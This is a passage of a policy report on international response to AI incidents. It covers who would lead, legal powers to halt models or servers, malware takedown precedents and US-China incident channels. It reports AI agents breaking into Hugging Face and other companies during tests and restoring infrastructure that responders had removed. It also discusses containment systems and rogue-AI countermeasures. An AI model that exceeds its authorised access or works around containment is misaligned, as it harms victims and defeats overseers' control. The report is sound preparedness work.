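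The AI Security Institute would most likely advise the NCSC, and the two already work together on testing models. The Institute could explain what a particular model can do and how it tends to behave, which the NCSC might not know.

Officials designed this system mainly for attacks on Britain. If Britain were country A in the four-country example, a British company's agents would be damaging hospitals abroad, and Britain would have no emergency at home and no obvious lead department. The NCSC would hear from its foreign counterparts, the institute would know the model, and the science ministry would know the company. The Cabinet Office could bring them together, but someone would first have to decide that another country's emergency justified doing so.

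China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the risks that require monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to make AI controllable.

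TC260, a national standards committee, issued more detailed guidance in September 2025. It sorts incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and guides companies through the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. It covers model tampering and cyber attacks that use AI. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless find that China's existing AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped.

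The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, would probably lead the response to a live incident. Under a 2017 plan, it coordinates the national response to cyber incidents, and the government can set up a special command for the worst ones. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, provides technical support. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, much sooner than European or American rules require. This requirement should give Chinese leaders early information about an attack at home, but it does not oblige them to share that information with anyone abroad.

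### What international bodies can do

No international body has a mandate to run the response to an AI incident.

| Body | What its members have it do | What it lacks in a live incident |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Develop common methods for testing and measuring advanced models | Any operational role, and China as a member |
| G7 | Agree policy among seven rich democracies, including a 2023 code of conduct for AI developers | Permanent staff, and any authority over members |
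| OECD | Define AI incidents, collect news reports of them and suggest a common format for reporting | Any role while the incident is still going on |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Assess the evidence on AI, and give all governments a place to discuss it | Any emergency function |

The institutes' network is the most appealing candidate because its members understand the models and already know each other. Ten members, including the EU, launched it in November 2024. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which better reflects its focus on research rather than emergency response. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes adding a response network in which the institutes, including China's, would exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. Even the 24-hour deadline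 would fall at the end of the four-country timeline. Most of the institutes would also have to ask another agency to act on what they learned.

The G7 would be more useful for getting ministers on the phone. Its finance officials have practised responding to cyber emergencies together, and its leaders can issue a joint statement within hours. But Brazil and India are not members, so if B or C were one of them, a country where the servers are located would be missing from the call.

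The UN has one tool that could help immediately, a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents. It opened in 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined. D could use it to find a contact in C. However, the directory is voluntary, and a listed contact may be a diplomat who works only office hours. Police have a separate round-the-clock network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but Just Security notes that it is open only to countries that have joined the convention, and only for law enforcement.

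The UN Security Council is the only body here that could bind all four governments. It can order states to cooperate if it finds a threat to international peace. But the United States and China, where the developers of the leading models are based, can each veto its decisions. The Council would also need to agree on the facts before it could agree on an order.

### Four ways to choose a lead

Governments could agree in advance to give the lead to the developer's home country, the country hosting the servers, the country suffering the worst harm, or a standing international body. In the four-country example, these choices would put very different people in charge.

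| Who would lead | In the example | What the lead knows at hour 1 | What the lead knows at hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's home country | A | Nothing | Whatever the company tells it |
| The country hosting the servers | B or C | Nothing | B has D's message and can ask the provider about the customer. C has not read its message. |
| The country worst harmed | D | Several hospitals are failing | The traffic comes from B and C |
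| A standing international body | None exists | Nothing, unless D calls it | Whatever the governments pass on |

The best argument for letting A lead is that it can reach the company, which may be able to stop all the agents at once. Supervisors of global banks generally let the home authority lead for a similar reason. A can also ask for the logs, and its officials may know the company's engineers.

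But A has a strong interest in protecting its own company. A complete halt would lose the company customers, and perhaps its lead over foreign rivals, while the patients are voters in another country. A might sincerely believe the company's assurance that cutting off a few accounts was enough. A would also be deciding how much to tell D, which might later sue. A loses its main advantage if the servers in B and C hold copies of the model weights.

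In practice, this would usually make the United States the lead. The break-ins that became public in 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked. Other governments might hesitate to send their raw evidence to a response chaired by America's intelligence chief, since national CERTs already trust teams less when those teams are close to the security services. A more basic problem with this method is that nobody knows A's company is involved for the first six hours, so nobody could use it to choose a lead when D most needs one.

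If the country hosting the servers led, the authority in charge would be close to the machines. B's cloud provider, for example, can preserve data, identify the customer and cut the connection. But the example has two host countries, and there is no good way to choose between them. The country with the most servers could change overnight if agents used stolen credentials to rent more in a third country. Customers also often choose a server's location for price or speed, so a country could end up leading the response to an incident that neither began nor did harm there.

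B and C also have a financial interest in their cloud industries, which do not want to be known for suspending customers just because a foreign government says they should. Indifference is a more likely problem. C has no failing hospitals of its own, so it might leave the matter to the provider's lawyers until morning.

D has the strongest reason to hurry and is the only government with any information at hour 1. It can start leading before anyone knows the cause. It also knows things the other three do not, such as which hospital will run out of options first.

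D would be biased in the opposite direction from A. It would want everything switched off, including services that people in other countries rely on, and would suffer little if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. It may also want to keep evidence for a claim against the company. If hospitals began failing in two more countries at hour 10, the countries would argue over which was worst harmed. One might have more deaths and another more hospitals offline, and the totals would change every hour. The worst-harmed country might also lack the staff to lead the response.

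A standing international body would have no company, cloud industry or patients of its own to protect. If it had a duty officer on call at all hours, it could bring A, B and C together, which D may not have the contacts to do. But it would begin with less information than any of the four governments and depend on them and the company for everything it learned.

Such a body would have interests of its own, though. Like WHO during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, it might hesitate to anger governments, especially those of the few countries that host the leading developers. Those countries would probably pay much of its budget and could withdraw, as the United States did from WHO.

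The lead could instead change as the facts become clearer. D would take charge at first, because it is the only government that knows there is an emergency. Once B had identified the company, A would take over the effort to stop the agents, while D kept the final say on which hospitals to restore first. This would match the lead to the information each government has, but a handover takes time and details can get lost. D might also refuse to give up the lead to a government it had started to blame.

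### Doing without a lead

The four governments might do better with no single lead. Their technical teams would share what they knew, and each government would decide what to do on its own territory. B doesn't need D's permission to disconnect a server, or A's permission to call the provider. The central banks that cut interest rates together in October 2008 worked this way, and the registries that blocked the Conficker worm's addresses did too, though less tidily.

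This arrangement avoids the hardest political question, since no government has to accept another's orders. It also keeps working if one participant fails. If A led and its government was slow, B and C might wait for instructions, whereas separate authorities can start at once. EU-CyCLONe already coordinates countries that keep all their own powers.

The sexual images generated by the chatbot Grok are the usual evidence that countries need a lead authority. Just Security reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, a Brazilian prosecutor set a five-day deadline, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents. The company behind Grok responded by blocking such images only where they were illegal. The article attributes this to a lack of coordination. However, a lead authority probably would not have changed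 much unless it also had power over the company in every country. The case is stronger evidence that the countries should have agreed on what to demand from the company than that they needed a leader.

Separate decisions are more dangerous when one country's action changes what the agents do in another. OpenAI's agents, for example, quickly replaced the message board that responders had taken offline. If B shut down its servers at hour 6 while C's message was still unread, agents in C might copy themselves elsewhere or change their passwords. B might also destroy the records that C needed to find those agents. D might still prefer that B act immediately, since half the attack would stop, but B should know the risks before it acts.

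Technical teams can handle most of the response without a commander. One team has to call the others together, keep a single list of the accounts and addresses involved, and propose a time for B and C to act. D's CERT could do all three from hour 1, before anyone knew whose agents were involved, and could pass the work to a better-staffed team if the incident became too large for it. It would have no authority over the others, so if the governments disagreed about halting the whole model, D's CERT could only refer the dispute to ministers.

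## Who could order containment, and would the order work abroad?

If D's CERT referred a dispute about halting the model to ministers, the ministers could not settle it unless one of their governments had power over the company or the machines. Most such powers apply only within a country's borders, but an order from the developer's home government can halt a model everywhere the developer itself runs it.

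### Six places to stop an incident

The speeds in this table are rough, and assume that whoever is in control has already decided to act.

| Where | Who controls it | Speed | Legal order, if they refuse | Damage if the order is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own systems | The developer | Seconds to minutes | An order from the home government or a court there | Every customer of a halted model loses it |
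| Rented servers | The cloud provider | Minutes | An order from a court or regulator with power over the provider | An innocent customer's business stops, and evidence may disappear |
| Stolen credentials | Whoever issued them, such as a hospital | Minutes for one account, days for a whole network | Rarely needed, since the issuer is usually the victim | Staff cannot log in |
| Domain names and network traffic | Registries, internet providers and the victim's own network staff | Minutes on the victim's network, hours or days elsewhere | Usually a court order | Unrelated sites and services go offline |
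| Affected services | The hospital or other operator | Minutes | A direction from the sector's supervisor | Patients wait or go elsewhere |
| Copies of model weights | Whoever holds each copy | Depends on finding them | A search or seizure warrant in each country | Legitimate users lose their work |

Whoever controls the AI system can usually contain it without a legal order, either under a contract or because they own the equipment. Governments need an order when a company refuses to act, or when the company would rather have a judge's order to show a customer who objects.

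Blocking traffic may do more damage than officials expect, because unrelated services often share an address. Italy requires internet providers to block illegal football streaming sites within 30 minutes of a report on a national platform. In October 2024, a mistaken report led them to block part of Google Drive, and users across the country lost access for hours. A hospital that blocks an address only on its own network takes a smaller risk.

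With domain names, one country's order can work worldwide. An American company runs the .com registry, so an American court can take any .com name offline everywhere. Blocking the domain names used by the Conficker worm, however, required the agreement of registries in many countries. The damage from a mistaken order also spreads worldwide. In 2014 a federal court let Microsoft take over domains belonging to a company called No-IP because criminals were using them, and No-IP said that millions of its legitimate users lost service.

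### How fast a developer can stop its own model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, describes how the company now contains models during research and after release. Its central halt system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks all the work models do in the company's research, including training and testing, where the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were running.

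A research job has to send a request to the company's servers each time it needs more output from the model. When staff or a monitoring system order a halt, Control Room marks the job as stopped and the servers reject its next request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down, the servers reject all requests until it works again. OpenAI's public products run on a separate, more centralised system with its own means of taking a model offline, so the 35-second figure does not apply to them.

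This is much better than what OpenAI had in July. But the 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to stop, and reaching that decision took most of the 28 days between the first alert and the halt.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers of this kind partly because companies can install them now with little political difficulty. Harsher measures, such as cutting off parts of a national network, need national-security authorisation. A government that relies on a company's circuit-breaker still needs a way to make the company use it.

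### What the United States can order

The clearest test so far came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US government order at 5.21 p.m. Washington time to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic had done so and that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

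A single letter therefore shut down a model worldwide within about a day, without a court hearing or any foreign government's consent. The home authority's order can be effective abroad, at least when the company cooperates.

The case also shows how much harm a mistaken order could do. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details, and the company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such evidence. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). If the order was a mistake, customers needlessly lost access to the models for 18 days.

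The government did not publish its legal basis for the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activity that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used such letters for sales of chip equipment to China, but never so broadly.

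Export controls are not well suited to containment because they govern what foreigners may receive. American customers lost access under the order only because Anthropic could not comply without cutting them off too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so there were no foreign customers for an export order to cut off.

Other American powers are no better suited to containment. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in a declared emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the transaction must involve a foreign interest. An American company's malfunctioning agents hardly meet that description, although courts often defer to presidents on what counts as an emergency. An older communications law lets the president close wire networks, but only during a war or the threat of one.

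The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue for damages and an injunction, and a federal judge can grant a temporary injunction within a day. But the law requires intent, which a victim would struggle to show if the AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Investigators can also use a warrant to seize servers or access infected computers remotely, but only in the United States.

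The American government could probably stop a model quickly by asking, and might be able to do so by order, though it has no statute written for that purpose. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU does have such a statute, the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of it since 2 August 2026. Under that article, the Commission may ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall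 AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission can use the power faster than most descriptions suggest. Cornelißen writes that a structured dialogue with the company usually comes first, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* says only that the AI Office "may" start one. The Commission must evaluate a model and find a serious, substantiated concern before it can demand measures to reduce a risk, but the article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling the model.

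Companies also have a right to be heard. The Act's recitals (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) give AI developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. That law gives a company at least ten working days to respond, but if a risk to health or safety is urgent, an authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

The Commission probably has the legal power to act within a day, but it is less certain that it would. It sent its first formal requests for information, the mildest of its new powers, on 24 August, three weeks after gaining those powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That pace is reasonable for routine supervision and is weak evidence of how the office would behave with hospitals failing. But nobody has yet used the power to restrict a model, and the first attempt would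 raise questions that lawyers would normally take weeks to answer.

Under Article 93, the Commission can make a company stop supplying a model in the EU, but it is unclear whether the Commission can make the company switch off the same model in California. The research model in the Hugging Face break-in was never on sale, so the Commission would have had nothing to withdraw. Any fine would come long after the emergency.

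Under NIS2, national authorities can give cloud providers and hospitals binding instructions on measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident. This power is less noticed but may be more useful. No one has tested whether it would cover an instruction to suspend a customer whose agents are attacking somebody else.

China's government would face fewer legal doubts at home. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must register their models and pass a security assessment, so officials know whom to call. China's cybersecurity law also allows temporary limits on network communications in a designated area during a major security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves them.

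### Asking police in another country for help

A government with no power over a foreign server can ask the country where it is located to act. The Budapest Convention of 2001, which has about 80 parties, provides a round-the-clock police network for such requests. D's police could call their counterparts in B and C at hour 1 and ask them to preserve the data on the suspect servers. The provider then has to keep that data for at least 60 days while D prepares a full request. If the traffic came through a second provider in another country, B's police should quickly tell D enough to identify that provider.

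The convention is mainly about evidence, though, and preserving data doesn't stop the server. Parties must give their police the power to make data inaccessible during an investigation, so C could act under its own law. But the convention sets no deadline in hours for doing this at another country's request. A second protocol, opened for signature in 2022, would speed up help when someone's life or safety is at imminent risk. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and governments have been slow to ratify it.

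EU members have had a faster way to get data since 18 August 2026, when the EU's rules on electronic evidence began letting authorities in one member state send orders directly to a service provider in another. In an emergency that threatens life, the provider has eight hours to hand over the data.

The UN adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It copies much of the Budapest Convention, including the round-the-clock contacts and the rules on preserving data. Its main advantage in an AI incident is that it could include countries outside the Budapest Convention, such as China and Russia. Both signed in Hanoi, as did the EU and dozens of other countries, but the United States did not. Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the convention, fearing that governments would use it to pursue critics and security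 researchers. It needs 40 ratifications and is not yet in force.

Both conventions also assume that there is a crime to investigate. D's police can reasonably suspect one when several hospitals fail at the same time, so they could start making requests. If it then turned out that nobody had intended the agents' actions, a cautious official in C might ask whether the treaty still applied.

### Removing PlugX, 2024 to 2025

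A clean-up of the PlugX malware shows that police in several countries can remove malware from infected computers when they have legal authority and plenty of time. PlugX lets an attacker control a computer remotely. The version in this case spread through USB sticks, and the US Justice Department said the Chinese government had paid the hackers who developed it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sekoia, a French security company, takes over an internet address that infected computers contact for instructions. It costs $7. |
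| April 2024 | Sekoia publishes its findings and offers governments a way to delete the malware. |
| 18 July 2024 | French gendarmes start deleting it, under the Paris prosecutor's direction and with Europol's support. |
| August 2024 | The FBI gets the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. |
| 3 January 2025 | The last American warrant expires. |
| 14 January 2025 | The Justice Department announces that the FBI has removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. |

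Computers at 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses contacted Sekoia's server every day. The malware contained a command to delete itself, so whoever controlled the server could remove it from any infected computer that contacted it. Sekoia could technically have sent that command to infected computers worldwide in the autumn of 2023.

Because changing the contents of someone else's computer is illegal in many countries even when the change is helpful, Sekoia asked each country's authorities to decide whether to allow the clean-up in their own territory. According to the company, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks and 22 showed interest in the clean-up, but only ten completed the legal steps. Sekoia sent the delete command to 5,539 addresses in those ten countries. In France, prosecutors had estimated about 3,000 infected computers.

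The FBI worked with the French authorities but still needed an American court's permission. American warrants of this kind last at most 14 days, which probably explains why the FBI needed nine warrants. It tested the command beforehand to check that it deleted only the malware and did not collect anyone's files. Afterwards, it told the owners of the affected computers through their internet providers.

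This work was careful, and no serious damage to the cleaned computers has come to light, but it was slow. Ten months passed between Sekoia's purchase and the first removals in France. Some of that time went on research and most of the rest on legal preparation. Most of the affected countries never took part. The delay mattered little because the malware was several years old and the attackers had apparently abandoned it. With live agents, governments would have to prepare the warrants and agreements before the incident.

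### Acting on a foreign server without consent

In 2019, French gendarmes took over a server in France that controlled another piece of malware, Retadup, and used it to clean more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. They did not get separate permission from every country where the computers were located, and no government appears to have objected publicly. The comparison with PlugX is imperfect, but it suggests that police can clean far fewer computers if they wait for every country's consent.

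Traditionally, a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The Budapest Convention makes a narrow exception that lets police read data stored in another member country if the data is public or if someone with the legal right to disclose it agrees. The exception does not let them switch off a server there.

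Governments disagree about how the rule applies to computers. France said in 2019 that another state's unauthorised penetration of French computer systems may violate French sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law contained no such specific rule on cyber operations, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. If C took the French view and D the British one, D could disable a server in C believing this was lawful, and C could treat it as a violation.

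D might also argue necessity, which under international law can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Failing hospitals are plausibly a grave danger. But D would struggle to show that it had no other way, because at hour 6 it has sent one message to an inbox in C and has not yet telephoned the provider, which could lawfully suspend the server in minutes. D also could not argue that C knowingly let its territory be used for the attack, because nobody in C has read the message.

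The intrusion also raises practical objections. D cannot see what else runs on the server, which might also hold the records of a clinic in C. Officials in C who noticed a foreign state breaking into their country's computers during an unexplained attack might respond as if D were the attacker. And if D may do this to contain an incident, less scrupulous governments will claim the same right for bad purposes.

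Still, an absolute ban would be hard to defend if patients were dying, C's government and the provider had both failed to answer, and D could cut one connection without affecting anything else. A state in that position should probably act, tell C at once, and accept that it may owe compensation. Governments could avoid much of the problem by consenting in advance to specific, limited measures, on the condition that they are notified immediately.

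### Copies of the weights

Orders to a developer are of little use once it has released a model's weights openly, because copies can run without the developer's involvement. The developer can withdraw the licence, but that only makes further use unlawful and does not stop the copies from running.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, and some did, but the weights stayed in circulation.

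EU law distinguishes withdrawal, which prevents further supply, from recall, which gets a product back from users or disables it. The Commission could order the withdrawal of open weights, and large download sites would probably comply. A recall would require the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy. Recalling stolen weights would also require the cooperation of whoever holds them, and a thief is even less likely to cooperate.

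Governments still have some means of containment, because running many copies of a very capable model takes a lot of expensive hardware, much of which belongs to cloud providers and other large companies. These companies can stop a copy running on their own servers, no matter who made the model. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve their tracking of computing resources, which would help responders find those servers. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

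*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three measures that one government might carry out quickly by itself if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. The government could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled electronics below, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system. According to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of these is a reliable solution, and each carries great uncertainty, severe side effects and practical obstacles.

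The pulse would destroy hospitals' equipment and power supplies along with the AI system's. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no one can switch them all off centrally. The specialised programs would be another set of AI systems acting on other people's computers. The assessment is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that governments have a last resort if ordinary measures fail.

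Less drastic shutdowns could also be very harmful. Gruetzemacher points out that cutting power could affect life-support equipment and argues that countries should prepare food, medicine and electricity supplies for the effects of containment itself. Leaders who know the harm will be manageable are more likely to approve a shutdown when they need one.

### The orders available in the four-country example

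Suppose again that the company in A is Californian and that B, C and D are EU members.

| Country | What its authorities could order | Effect in the other countries |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | The company to halt the model, through an export control letter or a court injunction, if the law stretches that far | Stops the agents in B and C if the model runs on the company's machines |
| **B** | The provider to suspend the servers, through a court or possibly the cybersecurity authority | None, unless the provider also operates in C |
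| **C** | The same as B, once somebody reads D's message | As for B |
| **D** | Hospitals to disconnect, and internet providers to block traffic from B and C | None, though D's police can order providers in B and C to hand over data |

If the model runs on the company's machines, the company can cut off the accounts itself, so an order may be unnecessary. If D wanted the whole model halted and the company thought that excessive, D could not compel it. D could ask the Commission to restrict the model in the EU, and the company could comply by refusing requests from European servers, including the rented ones in B and C. Every other European customer would then lose the model too. A request to Washington would probably be quicker, but the American government would be weighing an American company's losses against foreign patients' needs.

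If the rented servers hold copies of the weights, A's powers are nearly useless. The provider in B suspends its servers voluntarily, but the provider in C wants a court order, and no one in C's government is awake to seek one.

D can avoid part of that delay by using the EU's rules on electronic evidence. If its police sent an emergency order to the provider in C at hour 6, the customer's details would be due by hour 14, whether or not C's government had read its messages. Those details might lead D to the company or to other servers the customer had rented, but the agents in C would keep running in the meantime.

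NIS2 may offer a quicker solution, because it generally assigns supervision of a cloud provider to the country of its main EU establishment, wherever its servers are. If one company rents out the servers in both B and C and has its European headquarters in B, B's cybersecurity authority supervises both sites. That authority could instruct the company to suspend the customer everywhere, if its power to give binding instructions covers such a case. But if the headquarters are in C, even B's authority may have to wait until someone in C is awake.

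## Would the United States and China warn each other in time?

In the four-country example, the delays come from sleeping officials and cautious companies. A rival government might also choose not to answer. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December neither appeared to have announced that it was open. Earlier hotlines suggest that either government would probably send a warning if it feared the other would mistake the incident for an attack, but it might well stay silent if it thought nobody could trace the incident.

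### What the two governments agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). US and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier. Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (*US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, SecurityWeek, 2026).

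The published agreement on the channel is one sentence long. In the White House's version of 25 September, the countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day but wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House had said the two leaders agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

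Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, and that a wider dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The two governments also planned to compare methods of testing models before release. Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

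Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He does not mention the incident channel in Reuters' report of his remarks, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. The agreement would not cover agents that no military had launched, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

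### What nobody has defined

The descriptions of the channel differ on which incidents it covers.

| Description | Incidents covered |
|---|---|
| American proposal, September | AI incidents that could affect national security |
| White House text, 25 September | "SI incidents" |
| Chinese State Council text, 26 September | "AI incidents" |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November | Serious incidents involving either country's models |

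The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why the wording matters. It was arguably a serious incident involving an American model, so by Bessent's description the United States should have told China. But the agents were not known to have harmed anyone in China, and a full account would have revealed a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. American officials would have been very unlikely to send that message voluntarily.

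Bessent's description also assumes that each government knows when one of its country's models is involved. Anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models and run them anywhere. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack American hospitals, China's government might learn of it from the news. A channel for such cases has to let the victim's government ask questions and the developer's government send warnings.

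Public statements also do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They set no deadline for a message or a reply, and they include no list of facts that the sender must disclose.

China's commerce ministry said that the September discussion of AI was the first under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trade officials meet often, which should help keep AI on the agenda. But they do not respond to computer attacks, so a warning would have to reach the agencies that do. A dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

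### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled sending urgent telegrams home through a commercial telegraph company, whose messenger collected them by bicycle.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened that August. It connected teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages were easier to translate accurately and gave leaders time to think. Staff at both ends were on duty day and night and tested the line every hour, so that they would notice a fault before it could do harm in a crisis.

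Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going only to investigate. Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

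This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI channel, because the message explained something alarming that the other side was about to see. It was also easy for the Americans to send, since it revealed no secret and Soviet forces could check the explanation by watching the aircraft.

A 1971 agreement between the same two countries dealt more directly with accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if the detection could create such a risk. A government could therefore send a message before it knew what was happening, as D would need to do at hour 1.

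Computer attacks have been harder to discuss this way. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange questions about cyber incidents through centres that already handled nuclear messages around the clock. The Obama administration used this arrangement in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning but falsely denied interfering.

### When China did not answer

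On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed at a Chinese base without permission. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts for hours but reached no one who would talk. About twelve hours passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

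The two defence ministries had no direct line until 2008, although people often cite this case as a failure of the military hotline. A direct line between the two countries' presidents had opened in 1998.

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. The military line already existed, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talking. China had suspended several other military channels in August 2022, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore them.

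Analysts usually give two explanations for such silences. Chinese officials may lack permission to speak until the leadership has settled its position, which can take many hours. Some in Beijing also think that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate near China by making it safer to do so. The leadership might solve the first problem by authorising a duty officer in advance to exchange technical facts without discussing blame. Better equipment would not remove the second objection, which is political. That objection may apply less to AI accidents, because neither side wants to make it safer for the other to cause them.

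Chinese officers sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, told his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, by phone that none was coming. It is probably easier to reassure a worried rival than to discuss an incident for which each government already blames the other.

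During Xi's September visit, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel. If a cyber attack of unknown origin hit a military network, officers might well try the military line first, so the people who staff the two channels would need to talk to each other.

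### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear power station, and Swedish officials soon suspected a Soviet source. Moscow issued a short announcement that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

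Governments wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months, and adopted it in September 1986. The Soviet Union joined, as did the United States and China. It settles most of what the AI channel leaves open:

- A country must notify when an accident at a civilian or military nuclear facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter to another country's safety.
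- It must do so "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must tell both the agency and the countries that may suffer.
- The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Later ones cover its likely cause and development, measurements of the release, and steps to protect the public.
- Every member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open at all hours.

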